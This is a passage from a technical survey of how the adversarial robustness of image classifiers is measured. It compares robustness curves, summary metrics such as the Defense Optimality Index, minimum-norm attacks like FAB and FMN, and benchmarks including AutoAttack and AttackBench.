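The best evidence on real models comes from Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They evaluated 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranked the models at each. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

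Some of this movement is probably noise. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%. The standard error with 1,000 images is about 1.5 points, although testing every model on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise. A model in such a cluster can change rank by several places without any real difference in robustness.

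Other reversals are too large to explain this way. They become visible when the order at one budget is set against the order by the whole curve, for which Scionis and colleagues estimated every image's adversarial distance with a combination of minimum-norm attacks. They summarise the distances in a Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they note the largest distance that any model in the collection achieves. These best distances define the "defence frontier", the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real one. The index is

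DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the frontier's curve.

Both areas extend to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Because no model has a distance beyond that budget, the area identity implies that the index equals the model's mean distance divided by the mean of the best distances. The denominator is the same for every model, so ranking models by the index gives the same order as ranking them by mean distance.

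Three CIFAR-10 models show how far the two orders can differ under ℓ2:

| Model | Norm used in training | Robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 | Rank | DOI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 71.1% | 4th | 59.5% | 8th |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14th | 73.9% | 3rd |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 58.9% | 16th | 60.4% | 7th |

Scionis and colleagues show that although C19 leads C9 by twelve points at the standard budget, the two curves cross at a larger budget, and C9 has a slightly larger mean distance. On ImageNet, two models are nearly tied at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, with 53.9% and 53.8%, but their indices are 75.0% and 83.9%. The second model's mean distance is therefore about 12% larger.

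In the same data, a single budget approximates the full curve fairly well on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, at least for the 20 models tested. Ranking them at 8/255 gives nearly the same order as ranking them by DOI, and no model's two ranks differ by more than two places. C6, which has the highest DOI, ranks third at 8/255, just over a point behind the leaders. Twelve of the models had been trained under ℓ∞ alone. The same approximation fails under ℓ2, which a reader could not tell from the result at one budget.

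### The norm matters more than the budget

A robustness curve covers every budget but only one norm. Scionis and colleagues found that the order of the CIFAR-10 models changes drastically from one norm to the next. Here are the DOI values of five models, with their ranks among the 20:

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C16 | ℓ0 | 72.2% (1st) | 17.3% (18th) | 19.9% (18th) | 13.5% (18th) |
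| C8 | ℓ1 | 63.4% (3rd) | 81.9% (1st) | 73.9% (3rd) | 43.3% (16th) |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 50.1% (5th) | 64.1% (2nd) | 82.0% (1st) | 54.5% (12th) |
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 36.0% (13th) | 25.5% (14th) | 54.2% (16th) | 87.7% (1st) |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6% (2nd) | 60.0% (3rd) | 60.4% (7th) | 45.6% (15th) |

In each norm, the model that ranks first was trained in that norm. C9 was trained against three norms at once, but it is not robust in every norm, ranking only fifteenth under ℓ∞. C10 and C11 are the same size and come from the same developers, who trained C10 under ℓ∞ and C11 under ℓ2. C10 ranks ninth under ℓ∞ and C11 twelfth, but under ℓ0 C11 ranks fifth and C10 nineteenth.

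The rankings of the ImageNet models differ much less between norms than those of the CIFAR-10 models. Three ImageNet models are among the top four in every norm. All ten were trained under ℓ∞, so part of the variation in the CIFAR-10 rankings must come from the variety of norms used to train those models.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* points out that at any given ε, the ℓ∞ curve is the lowest, because an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows every change that an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget of ε allows. It concludes that a model shown to be robust under ℓ∞ is also robust in the other norms. That is correct when ε is the same for every norm, but evaluations normally use a different ε for each norm. A model that resists every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 changes of 8/255, or about 0.03, which is a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget. C6 shows how little this guarantee helps in practice.

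Even linear classifiers can switch ranks in robustness. Changing the norm only stretches a linear classifier's robustness curve, but the amount of stretching depends on the classifier's weights. In one example, the inputs (1, 0.8) and (3, 0) both belong to the positive class. One classifier uses the sign of the first coordinate, x₁, and the other uses the sign of the sum, x₁ + x₂.

| | x₁ classifier | x₁ + x₂ classifier |
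|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distances | 1 and 3 | 0.9 and 1.5 |
| ℓ2 distances | 1 and 3 | 1.27 and 2.12 |

Under ℓ∞, the first classifier is at least as robust as the second at every budget. Under ℓ2, the curves cross, with the second classifier more robust at 1.1 and the first more robust at 2.5. Risse and colleagues give a similar example and also found a reversal at standard budgets on CIFAR-10. One network was more robust than another at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 but less robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, although the curves for the two norms looked much alike.

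### Reducing the curve to one number

If one model's curve lies above another's at every budget, there is little need for a summary, because the upper curve will rank first or tie on mean distance, median distance and the area up to any limit. When curves cross, choosing a summary means choosing how much weight to give each budget.

McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, start from a formula that makes this decision explicit. They define robustness as

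∫ (performance at size ε) × p(ε) dε,

where p is a probability distribution over the sizes of perturbation that the system will meet. A benchmark with one budget puts all the probability on that budget. A mean distance is what results, up to a constant factor, if every size from zero to the largest distance is equally likely. Neither is a realistic picture of an attacker, but the formula at least shows what one has assumed.

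The mean distance weights all budgets equally, so a few very robust images can dominate it. It is also a poor guide to robustness at any particular budget. Since the curve never rises, the rectangle of width ε and height ρ(ε) fits under it, which gives ρ(ε) ≤ mean/ε. But the mean gives no lower bound on ρ(ε) above zero. A model could have an enormous mean distance because of one image in a hundred and fail on all the others at 1/255.

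A practical difficulty is that attacks don't always find an error. One image without a measured distance leaves the mean undefined, and evaluators deal with this by stopping at an upper limit M. The area under the curve up to M is the mean of the distances after every distance above M has been reduced to M. For models A and B, the results are:

| Upper limit M | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
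| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.5 |

A is ahead for limits between 1 and 3, and B is ahead for limits above 3. Measuring the area up to a preset limit therefore still requires choosing a budget, though the choice affects the area more gradually than it affects the curve's height at a single budget.

The median distance is the budget at which the curve falls through 50%. A few failed attacks or extreme distances barely affect it, because it depends only on the middle of the sorted distances. It also needs no upper limit as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. For a model with robust accuracy of 51% at 8/255, the median is just above 8/255. The median hides both ends of the curve, where images fail at very small budgets or withstand very large ones. If the model misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images, the median is zero regardless of the rest.

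The Defense Optimality Index has the same equal weights and blind spots as the mean, but it adds a scale from 0 to 1 that depends on the other models in the collection. If A and B are the only two models, the best distances are 2, 2, 6 and 6, with a mean of 4, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.875. If a third model with distances 12, 0, 0 and 0 is added, the mean of the best distances rises to 6.5. The scores of A and B then fall to 0.31 and 0.54, although neither model has changed and B still ranks above A. Scionis and colleagues address this by publishing a fixed reference collection. Their upper limit is harmless because it exceeds every measured distance. However, they measure distances only with attacks that use gradients, so a model that masks its gradients could score too high.

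In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) measure the accuracy-robustness area, which lies between a model's accuracy curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier that ignores its input (10% on CIFAR-10). The area ends where the two meet, so its upper limit depends on the model and nobody has to choose an ε.

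The baseline corrects a flaw in the mean distance. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has an infinite distance on images of cats, so its mean is also infinite, but its accuracy-robustness area is zero.

Woods and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 networks, measuring each perturbation by its root-mean-square size, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values (here √3,072 ≈ 55). The first network had an accuracy of 90.9% on unperturbed images and fell to chance at about 0.03, and the area between its accuracy curve and chance was 0.0124. The second started at 68.4% and fell to chance at about 0.07, with an area of 0.0197. Both curves are roughly triangular, so half of base times height gives similar areas of ½ × 0.03 × (0.909 − 0.1) ≈ 0.0121 and ½ × 0.07 × (0.684 − 0.1) ≈ 0.0204. The curves cross at about 0.013, or 0.72 in ℓ2, so the first network is more accurate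 under smaller perturbations and the second under larger ones, until both are at chance.

By this measure the second network is almost 60% better, even though it gets nearly a third of ordinary images wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often anyone attacks. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because Woods and colleagues had to extrapolate the first network's curve from figures its developers sent them.

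**Expected viable performance.** McCoppin and colleagues object that a model near chance level is useless, so there is no point in crediting it for its accuracy at those budgets. They set a minimum accuracy τ and take the area under the curve only up to the first budget at which accuracy falls below τ. The user chooses this minimum accuracy, which determines the upper budget limit, instead of choosing the limit directly.

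The choice of τ can change which network scores highest. McCoppin and colleagues compared an undefended CIFAR-10 network with three that had been adversarially trained under ℓ2 at different budgets. The undefended network scored highest when τ was above roughly 95%, and the network trained at 0.25 scored highest when τ was between 85% and 95%. As τ fell further, networks trained at larger budgets scored highest. For users without a specific requirement, McCoppin and colleagues propose a default τ based on the number of classes, which is 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for a thousand. Those values are far below what most applications could tolerate, and close to the baseline that Woods and colleagues use.

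A hard threshold can also make the score very sensitive to small changes in τ. B's accuracy is exactly 50% at budgets from 1 to 6, so raising τ from 50% to 51% lowers its score from 3.5 to 1. McCoppin and colleagues mention softer thresholds as future work.

The following table gives all these summaries for A and B.

| Summary | Budgets that count | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 1.5 | 1.5 only | 100% | 50% |
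| Mean distance | all, equally | 2 | 3.5 |
| Area up to 2.5 | up to 2.5, equally | 2 | 1.75 |
| Median distance | the point where accuracy passes 50% | 2 | 3.5 |
| DOI, with A and B as the collection | all, equally | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Accuracy-robustness area, ten classes | those with accuracy above 10% | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy-robustness area, two classes | those with accuracy above 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
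| Expected viable performance, τ = 50% | those with accuracy of at least 50% | 2 | 3.5 |
| Expected viable performance, τ = 60% | those with accuracy of at least 60% | 2 | 1 |

(Any value from 1 to 6 splits B's images evenly. The median of 3.5 is the usual convention.)

B comes first in five rows and A in four. None of the nine numbers is wrong.

In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues propose the adversarial hypervolume, which measures confidence instead of accuracy. For each image and perturbation size, they look for the perturbation that gives the correct class the lowest probability, p. They convert p into a score of 1 + log(p)/log(m), where m is the number of classes, and count negative scores as zero. With ten classes, the score is 1 at p = 1, about 0.7 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0.1. The hypervolume adds up these scores from zero to a preset ε, in ten equal steps,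 and averages over images. It weights all budgets up to ε equally and excludes larger ones. Guo and colleagues set ε to 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 2.5 under ℓ2.

This measure can distinguish two models that fail on the same images at the same budgets if one loses confidence sooner. But doubling all of a network's logits also changes its probabilities, and therefore the hypervolume, even though every prediction and every adversarial distance stays the same. An image can also add to the score after the network has begun to misclassify it. For example, if the correct class has a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one has 0.55, the score is still 0.65.

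Guo and colleagues report several cases in which the model with the higher robust accuracy has the lower hypervolume. At least one of these mismatches seems to come from their attack, a reduced version of AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞, they report a robust accuracy of 64.23% and a hypervolume of 0.7075 for a ResNet-18, and 60.27% and 0.7502 for a larger WideResNet-34-10 from the same developers. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, also lists the larger network at 60.27%, but lists a ResNet-18 from the same work, with the same accuracy on unperturbed images, at only 55.54%. With those accuracies, the larger network scores higher on both measures. The reduced attack probably missed errors on the smaller network. In another pair, the mismatch remains with the RobustBench accuracies, as one model has 67.31% and a hypervolume of 0.7019 and the other has 64.20% and 0.7113.

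### The case for a fixed budget

A fixed budget is still useful when we know the largest change an attacker can make. Robust accuracy at that size is then the quantity we need, because it is the share of inputs that are safe. A mean or an area doesn't give us that share. Performance at much larger budgets may not matter, and some of it may be illusory, because a large enough change can turn an image into an example of another class.

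A shared budget also makes results comparable. RobustBench set out to track progress across a field with more than 3,000 papers, many of which had overestimated the robustness of their own defences. Attacks designed for a particular defence are often stronger, but they take a lot of time and can't be standardised, so the benchmark treats them as a supplement to AutoAttack. To make sure a standard attack can test models fairly, it accepts only those that have gradients that aren't zero throughout, make deterministic predictions, and don't run an optimisation procedure for every input.

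Computing time used to be a strong argument against measuring the whole curve. AutoAttack has to be run again at every budget, and Risse and colleagues named computing time as a limitation of their proposal. The gap between measuring a curve and measuring at one budget is now smaller. On the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues set aside for testing, AutoAttack needed between 192 and 6,691 passes through the network per image at one ℓ∞ budget. Their combinations of minimum-norm attacks needed 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes for the whole curve, depending on the precision wanted. For the most robust models, the 4,000-pass curve needed fewer passes than AutoAttack at a single budget.

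Benchmarks have not changed accordingly. In May 2026, the RobustBench package page still used one budget per table. The best robust accuracies were 73.71% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 84.97% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 42.66% on CIFAR-100 and 59.68% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 model that scores 75.28% under AutoAttack ranked second under ℓ∞ with 73.10%. Croce and colleagues aim to report the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each model, so the lower figure presumably reflects a stronger attack.

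OODRobustBench, a separate benchmark for conditions that a model's developers did not prepare for, adds a second ℓ∞ budget of 12/255 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet. Testing at a second budget can expose a reversal like the one between adversarial training and the robust loss, but it doesn't show where the curves cross. If two curves cross twice between the budgets, the same model will be ahead at both.

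## How is the distance to the decision boundary estimated by attack?

A robustness curve needs the adversarial distance r(x) of every test image. Finding it means solving the minimum-norm problem:

minimise ‖δ‖, provided that the classifier is wrong on x + δ and every pixel value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that finding the exact distance to a neural network's decision boundary is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Exact solvers exist for some kinds of network, but they are far too slow for large ones. Researchers therefore rely on attacks that follow gradients to a nearby misclassified input, without proof that it is the nearest.

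The distance d(x) to any error that an attack finds is an upper bound on r(x), and we can set d(x) to infinity if the attack finds none. The estimated robustness curve, the share of images with d(x) > ε, therefore lies on or above the true curve at every budget. If one attack finds an error at 0.05 for an image and a second finds one at 0.03, we keep 0.03, and the curve drops a little between those two budgets. Adding attacks or running them longer can only lower the curve or leave it unchanged.

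### Four ways to search

Gradient descent can't be applied directly to the condition that the classifier is wrong, because a yes-or-no value has no useful gradient. Attack designers replace this condition with the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. The margin falls smoothly to zero as the input approaches the boundary.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear around the current point. For each wrong class, it applies the linear distance formula to the gap between the correct logit and that class's logit. It picks the nearest boundary and steps straight onto it:

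step = −(gap / squared length of the gap's gradient) × gradient of the gap.

DeepFool then linearises again at the new point and repeats until the predicted class changes. On a linear classifier with two classes, the first step gives the exact answer. On a network, the method is a heuristic with no guarantee of finding the minimum, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes. Each step starts where the last one ended, and the method does nothing to bring the search back towards the original image. It also stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, even if a closer one would be easy to find.

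Carlini and Wagner turned the condition into a penalty. For an attacker who accepts any wrong class, their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c × max(margin, 0),

where c is a positive weight. The penalty vanishes once the input is misclassified. From then on the attack only has the distance left to reduce, an advantage that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) contrasts with the cross-entropy loss of an earlier attack.

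The result depends on c. The linear classifier from earlier has weights (1, −2, 0.5), a score of 0.7 and an ℓ2 distance of about 0.31 to the boundary. With c = 0.1, the best trade-off is a change of length 0.11, which doesn't reach the boundary. The change grows in proportion to c and reaches the boundary when c is about 0.27. Increasing c further makes no difference. A network has no such clear threshold, and the value needed differs from image to image. If c is much too large, the penalty dominates the early steps and can push the search far past the boundary. The attack therefore finds c by binary search, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. Each value requires a new optimisation, and most implementations use 10,000 steps in total by default.

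The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) avoids these repeated runs. Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, describes a search that keeps a separate radius for each image and adjusts it along the way. Every iteration has two parts:

- a gradient step towards misclassification, after which the attack pulls the perturbation back inside the radius;
- an update of the radius, which shrinks if the current image is misclassified and grows if it isn't.

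If the radius changes by 10% at a time, an error at distance 0.50 shrinks it to 0.45. If the next step finds no error there, the radius grows back to about 0.50. The changes get smaller during the run, so the radius settles near the boundary. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), the original FMN starts from the unaltered image with an infinite radius, so the first steps can explore without a distance limit. FMN works in all four norms and doesn't need a misclassified image to start from.

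Croce and Hein designed the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) to repair DeepFool's weaknesses. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Linearise the network at the current point and pick the nearest boundary, as in DeepFool.
2. Find the point on that linearised boundary nearest to the current point, and the point on it nearest to the original image. Both must be valid images. (DeepFool ignores the pixel range at this stage and clips the result afterwards.)
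3. Move to a weighted average of these two points. The weight on the point nearest to the original is α = a/(a + b), where a and b are the distances to the linearised boundary from the current point and from the original. Croce and Hein cap α at 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10.
4. If the new point is misclassified, record its distance, then move 10% of the way back to the original before the next iteration.

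The attack also oversteps slightly in step 3, by 5% on those data sets, to cross the boundary sooner. It ends with a brief search along the line between its best result and the original image.

### FAB by hand

Suppose an input has two values, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and the margin is

margin = 1 − u − v².

The classifier is correct wherever the margin is positive. The original input, (0, 0.5), has a margin of 0.75. In this small case, we can use calculus to find the nearest boundary point, (0.217, 0.885), which is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.442. I leave out the 5% overstep to keep the arithmetic short.

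At the original input, the gradient of the margin is (−1, −1), with a squared length of 2. The step is 0.75/2 = 0.375 in each coordinate and leads to (0.375, 0.875), where the margin is −0.14. This point is misclassified and lies 0.530 from the original input. DeepFool would stop here, with a distance estimate 20% too large.

FAB moves 10% of the way back, to (0.338, 0.838), and linearises again. The second iteration ends at (0.323, 0.823), almost exactly on the boundary. So far the attack has only gone back along the line it came by, and this is about the smallest adversarial perturbation along that line.

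The third iteration leaves it. Moving back 10% gives (0.291, 0.791), where the margin is 0.084 and the gradient is (−1, −1.58). The nearest point on the linearised boundary is (0.315, 0.829), which is 0.045 away. The boundary point nearest the original input is (0.238, 0.877), which is 0.446 from that input. The weight is α = 0.045/(0.045 + 0.446) ≈ 0.092, and the weighted average is (0.308, 0.833).

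| Iteration | Linearised at | New point | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.375, 0.875) | 0.530 |
| 2 | (0.338, 0.838) | (0.323, 0.823) | 0.457 |
| 3 | (0.291, 0.791) | (0.308, 0.833) | 0.453 |
| 4 | (0.277, 0.800) | (0.295, 0.841) | 0.451 |
| 5 | (0.265, 0.807) | (0.283, 0.847) | 0.448 |

After five iterations the estimate is 1.5% too large. Jumping to (0.238, 0.877) in the third iteration would have been quicker, since that point is misclassified and lies at distance 0.446. The attack uses a small weight to prevent such jumps, because a linearisation is only reliable near the point where it was made, and on a real network the jump could land far from the boundary.

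The difference between the designs is large on real networks too. Croce and Hein attacked six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five ℓ2 budgets each. Averaged over the 30 cases, robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, 44.9% under PGD with 100 restarts and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. In one case, robust accuracy was 91 points higher under DeepFool than under the best attack. Under ℓ∞, PGD and FAB were nearly level, at 46.1% and 45.5%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in both norms.

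FAB covers all five budgets in one run, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took 12,093 seconds and PGD took 31,900, although Croce and Hein note that PGD could save time by skipping images already misclassified at a smaller budget.

### Small steps and early stopping

Siedel and colleagues tried a much simpler attack. It takes small PGD steps, checks the prediction after each one, and stops as soon as the prediction is wrong. The last step can overshoot the boundary by at most its own length, which they set to 0.0003 under ℓ∞, less than a tenth of one brightness level. With larger steps, the measured distances cluster at multiples of the step size. The path may not be the shortest route to the boundary, so the result is still an upper bound.

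This attack was compared with others from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox on 20 CIFAR-10 images. The toolbox's versions of PGD and AutoAttack use the whole budget even inside a loop designed to stop them early. DeepFool and the related NewtonFool stop once the model misclassifies the image, but under ℓ∞ they often returned large distances. The toolbox's iterated FGSM did too, although its developers intended it for estimating the distance to the boundary.

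No attack was best in every norm. Under ℓ∞, PGD with small steps found the smallest distance on average, though HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's output, found smaller distances on some images. Under ℓ2, Carlini and Wagner's attack tended to find the smallest distances but took about 40 times as long. Under ℓ1, the elastic-net attack, which penalises ℓ1 and ℓ2 size together, found the smallest distance on almost every image. Siedel and colleagues therefore ran both PGD with small steps and the strongest other attack for that norm on each image, and kept the smaller distance.

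They used this combination on 500 images and three networks. The noise-trained network was trained on randomly transformed, mixed and noisy images, but no adversarial ones.

| Network | Mean ℓ1 distance | Mean ℓ2 distance | Mean ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.66 | 0.146 | 0.0052 |
| Noise-trained | 7.67 | 0.305 | 0.0102 |
| Adversarially trained | not measured | 1.78 | not measured |

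Training with noise roughly doubled the distance to the decision boundary in every norm. The difference is barely visible at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (0.031), where PGD left the standard network with 0% accuracy and the noise-trained one with 1.4%. That budget is three times the noise-trained network's mean distance.

The 1.78 figure is less certain than the others. Both attacks failed on 4% of the adversarially trained network's images, and Siedel and colleagues assigned these the largest distance found for any other image. The true mean could therefore be higher than 1.78. Still, 1.78 is twelve times the standard network's mean, and substituting values for 4% of the images can't account for much of that difference.

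### Scoring an attack without the right answer

Designers of new attacks usually compare them with older ones on their own choice of networks, settings and computing time, and the new attack usually wins. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) built *AttackBench* to compare attacks on equal terms. Since nobody knows r(x), they run every attack on every image and keep the smallest distance found for each image. The curve built from these distances is the benchmark's estimate of the true curve, and Scionis and colleagues call this estimate the "attack frontier".

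An attack's score depends on how closely its own curve approaches the frontier. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and take all areas from 0 to ε₀:

optimality = (ρ(0) × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) × ε₀ − area under the frontier).

The product ρ(0) × ε₀ is the area under the curve for an attack that never finds an error within ε₀. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the frontier on every image scores 1. Scionis and colleagues use the same formula and call it the Attack Optimality Index (AOI).

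Here are the distances found by two attacks on four images that the network classifies correctly.

| Image | Attack P | Attack Q | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The frontier reaches zero at ε₀ = 4, so any distance above 4 counts as 4. The areas then equal the mean distances, which are 2.75 for P, 3 for Q and 2.5 for the frontier. P scores (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5) ≈ 0.83 and Q scores 0.67. Together they score 1, because each finds closer errors on images where the other does worse.

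AttackBench covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, run on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack may use up to 2,000 passes per image, including both forward passes, which compute a prediction, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. The benchmark counts the passes itself and keeps the closest misclassified input found at any point, since some implementations return their last result instead of their best. It runs attacks that use a fixed perturbation budget at up to ten budgets per image, doubling or halving the budget until it has bracketed the boundary and then narrowing the gap by binary search.

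Averaged over the CIFAR-10 networks, the best scores were:

- **ℓ0:** 98.4% for σ-zero, an attack built for this norm;
- **ℓ1:** 93.2% for PDPGD, which adjusts its penalty weight during the search;
- **ℓ2:** 92.9% for DDN, which adjusts a radius much as FMN does, level with APGD;
- **ℓ∞:** 97.6% for a version of APGD aimed at particular wrong classes.

APGD is a form of PGD that sets its own step size. Its developers designed it for fixed budgets, but with a search over budgets it was competitive with attacks designed to find minimum distances. FGSM, which uses a single gradient direction, reached 62.9% under ℓ∞ when the same search chose the step length.

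Nearly all of the strongest attacks normalise the gradient, so that its length doesn't determine the length of the step, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size.

The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, but the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the toolbox's default of starting the attack from five random points instead of one, which uses up the allowed passes before the search can reach small budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ2, the original APGD code scored 36.2%, while another library's version, which used a different loss, scored 95.9%. Several implementations crashed under certain conditions.

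DeepFool's poor results in the toolbox are only partly due to the toolbox's implementation. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, the toolbox version scored 47.9% and the original code scored 67.2%, while the best attack scored 98.9%.

In a short follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the consistently strong attacks and advise users to check an implementation before relying on it. Part of their concern is regulation, because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. A developer who tests with the 26% version of APGD could certify a network that the 90.9% version would break.

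### AutoAttack and its query-controlled rivals

If different attacks succeed on different images, an evaluator should run several. AutoAttack does this at a single budget. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), with four members:

- APGD on the usual cross-entropy loss;
- APGD on a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which stays the same if all logits are multiplied by the same number;
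- FAB;
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein wanted varied attacks because some fail badly on certain classifiers where at least one of the others works well. They also fixed every setting in advance, so developers can't weaken the test by tuning it.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks one after another and uses the later ones only on images where the earlier ones failed, so more robust models take more compute to evaluate. An evaluator can't set it to give a faster, approximate answer or a more thorough one. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced the hand-picked combination of attacks with one that an algorithm assembles, but still measured robustness at a single perturbation size.

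In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended the idea to whole curves. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, not all of which work in every norm. Each can also aim at any of the nine most likely wrong classes, and all but two can restart from five random points. The researchers ran every variant on 17 of their 30 models for up to 1,000 queries per image (a query is one forward or backward pass) and recorded the distances as each attack ran. They could then use these records to calculate how well any combination would have done, without rerunning the attacks.

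A greedy algorithm then sets the number of queries for each attack. Every attack starts at zero, and the algorithm repeatedly makes the change that raises the average AOI most per additional query. Suppose that extending one attack from 500 to 700 queries would add 0.4 points, and starting another with 100 queries would add 0.3. The algorithm starts the new attack, because that adds 0.003 points per query and the extension adds only 0.002. It can also take an attack from zero to 1,000 queries in one step, so it can still choose an attack that helps only after many queries. It stops when the query budget is used up or no change would raise the average AOI.

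Scionis and colleagues saved the combinations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger combination includes the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue later. At 4,000 queries under ℓ∞, the combination uses 800 queries for FMN and 3,200 for a new version of APGD, more than half of them for random restarts.

APGDmin, a new version of APGD, searches for the minimum distance in one run instead of using a separate run for each perturbation budget. It sets the initial radius with the linear distance formula. As in FMN, the radius shrinks towards the smallest distance found so far when the attack succeeds and grows when it fails. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves its step size and returns to the closest misclassified input found so far.

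The comparison with AutoAttack used the 13 models that had played no part in building the combinations. Because AutoAttack returns only one point of the curve, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines. At 12,000 queries, the results were:

| Norm | Models on which the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack, whole curve | Same, at the standard budget | Mean robust accuracy at the standard budget, compared with AutoAttack |
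|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A stronger attack leaves the model with lower accuracy. The ensemble improves on AutoAttack most clearly under ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble already matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard ℓ2 perturbation budget on all 13 models.

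Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is the better test at the standard budget, though not by much. The ensemble ties with it in four cases and beats it in one, by 0.2 points, or two images in a thousand. The ensemble's worst loss is 0.9 points. The greedy algorithm optimised for the whole curve, which puts the ensemble at some disadvantage in a comparison at one budget.

The whole-curve comparison is biased in the other direction because it uses straight lines between measured points. Where the robustness curve dips below such a line, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The average ℓ∞ scores are 99.6% for the ensemble and 99.2% for AutoAttack, close enough for this bias to matter. The ℓ2 scores are further apart, at 99.6% and 97.1%.

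More queries can only lower a curve, so Scionis and colleagues suggest screening new defences with fewer queries. One of their CIFAR-10 models, tested under ℓ∞ with 4,000 queries, already had a lower curve than another tested with 12,000, so they rejected it without running the other 8,000. This saves computing time, but the reference model's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it below the rejected model's.

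### Errors that the whole pool misses

An attack with an AOI of 99% comes close to the best result in its pool, but that result may be far from r(x). If an image's nearest error is at distance 1 and the closest error each attack finds is at distance 2, the frontier is at 2 and every attack receives a full score for that image. In the ℓ∞ results for eight of the 13 models, AutoAttack found errors within the standard budget that the 12,000-query ensemble missed.

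The risk of overestimating the distance is greatest for defences that hide their gradients. One CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training had logits so large that the computer rounded the cross-entropy gradient to zero. Croce and Hein measured its robust accuracy as 90.2% under PGD at 8/255. They then divided the logits by a million, which changes no prediction, and robust accuracy under PGD fell to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB uses differences between logits and gives the same result whatever the scale of the logits. It reduced robust accuracy on the original network to 0.3%.

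FAB does very badly on one network in AttackBench, although Croce and Hein concluded that it is robust to gradient masking. The network keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. Small changes to the input can switch activations on or off abruptly, so a linearisation is probably almost useless for locating the boundary. Under ℓ2, FAB and DeepFool both scored about 1% on this network, while the best version of APGD scored 95.8%. FAB found errors for more than 90% of the images, so its failure wasn't obvious, but the errors were so far from the original images that they added little to its score.

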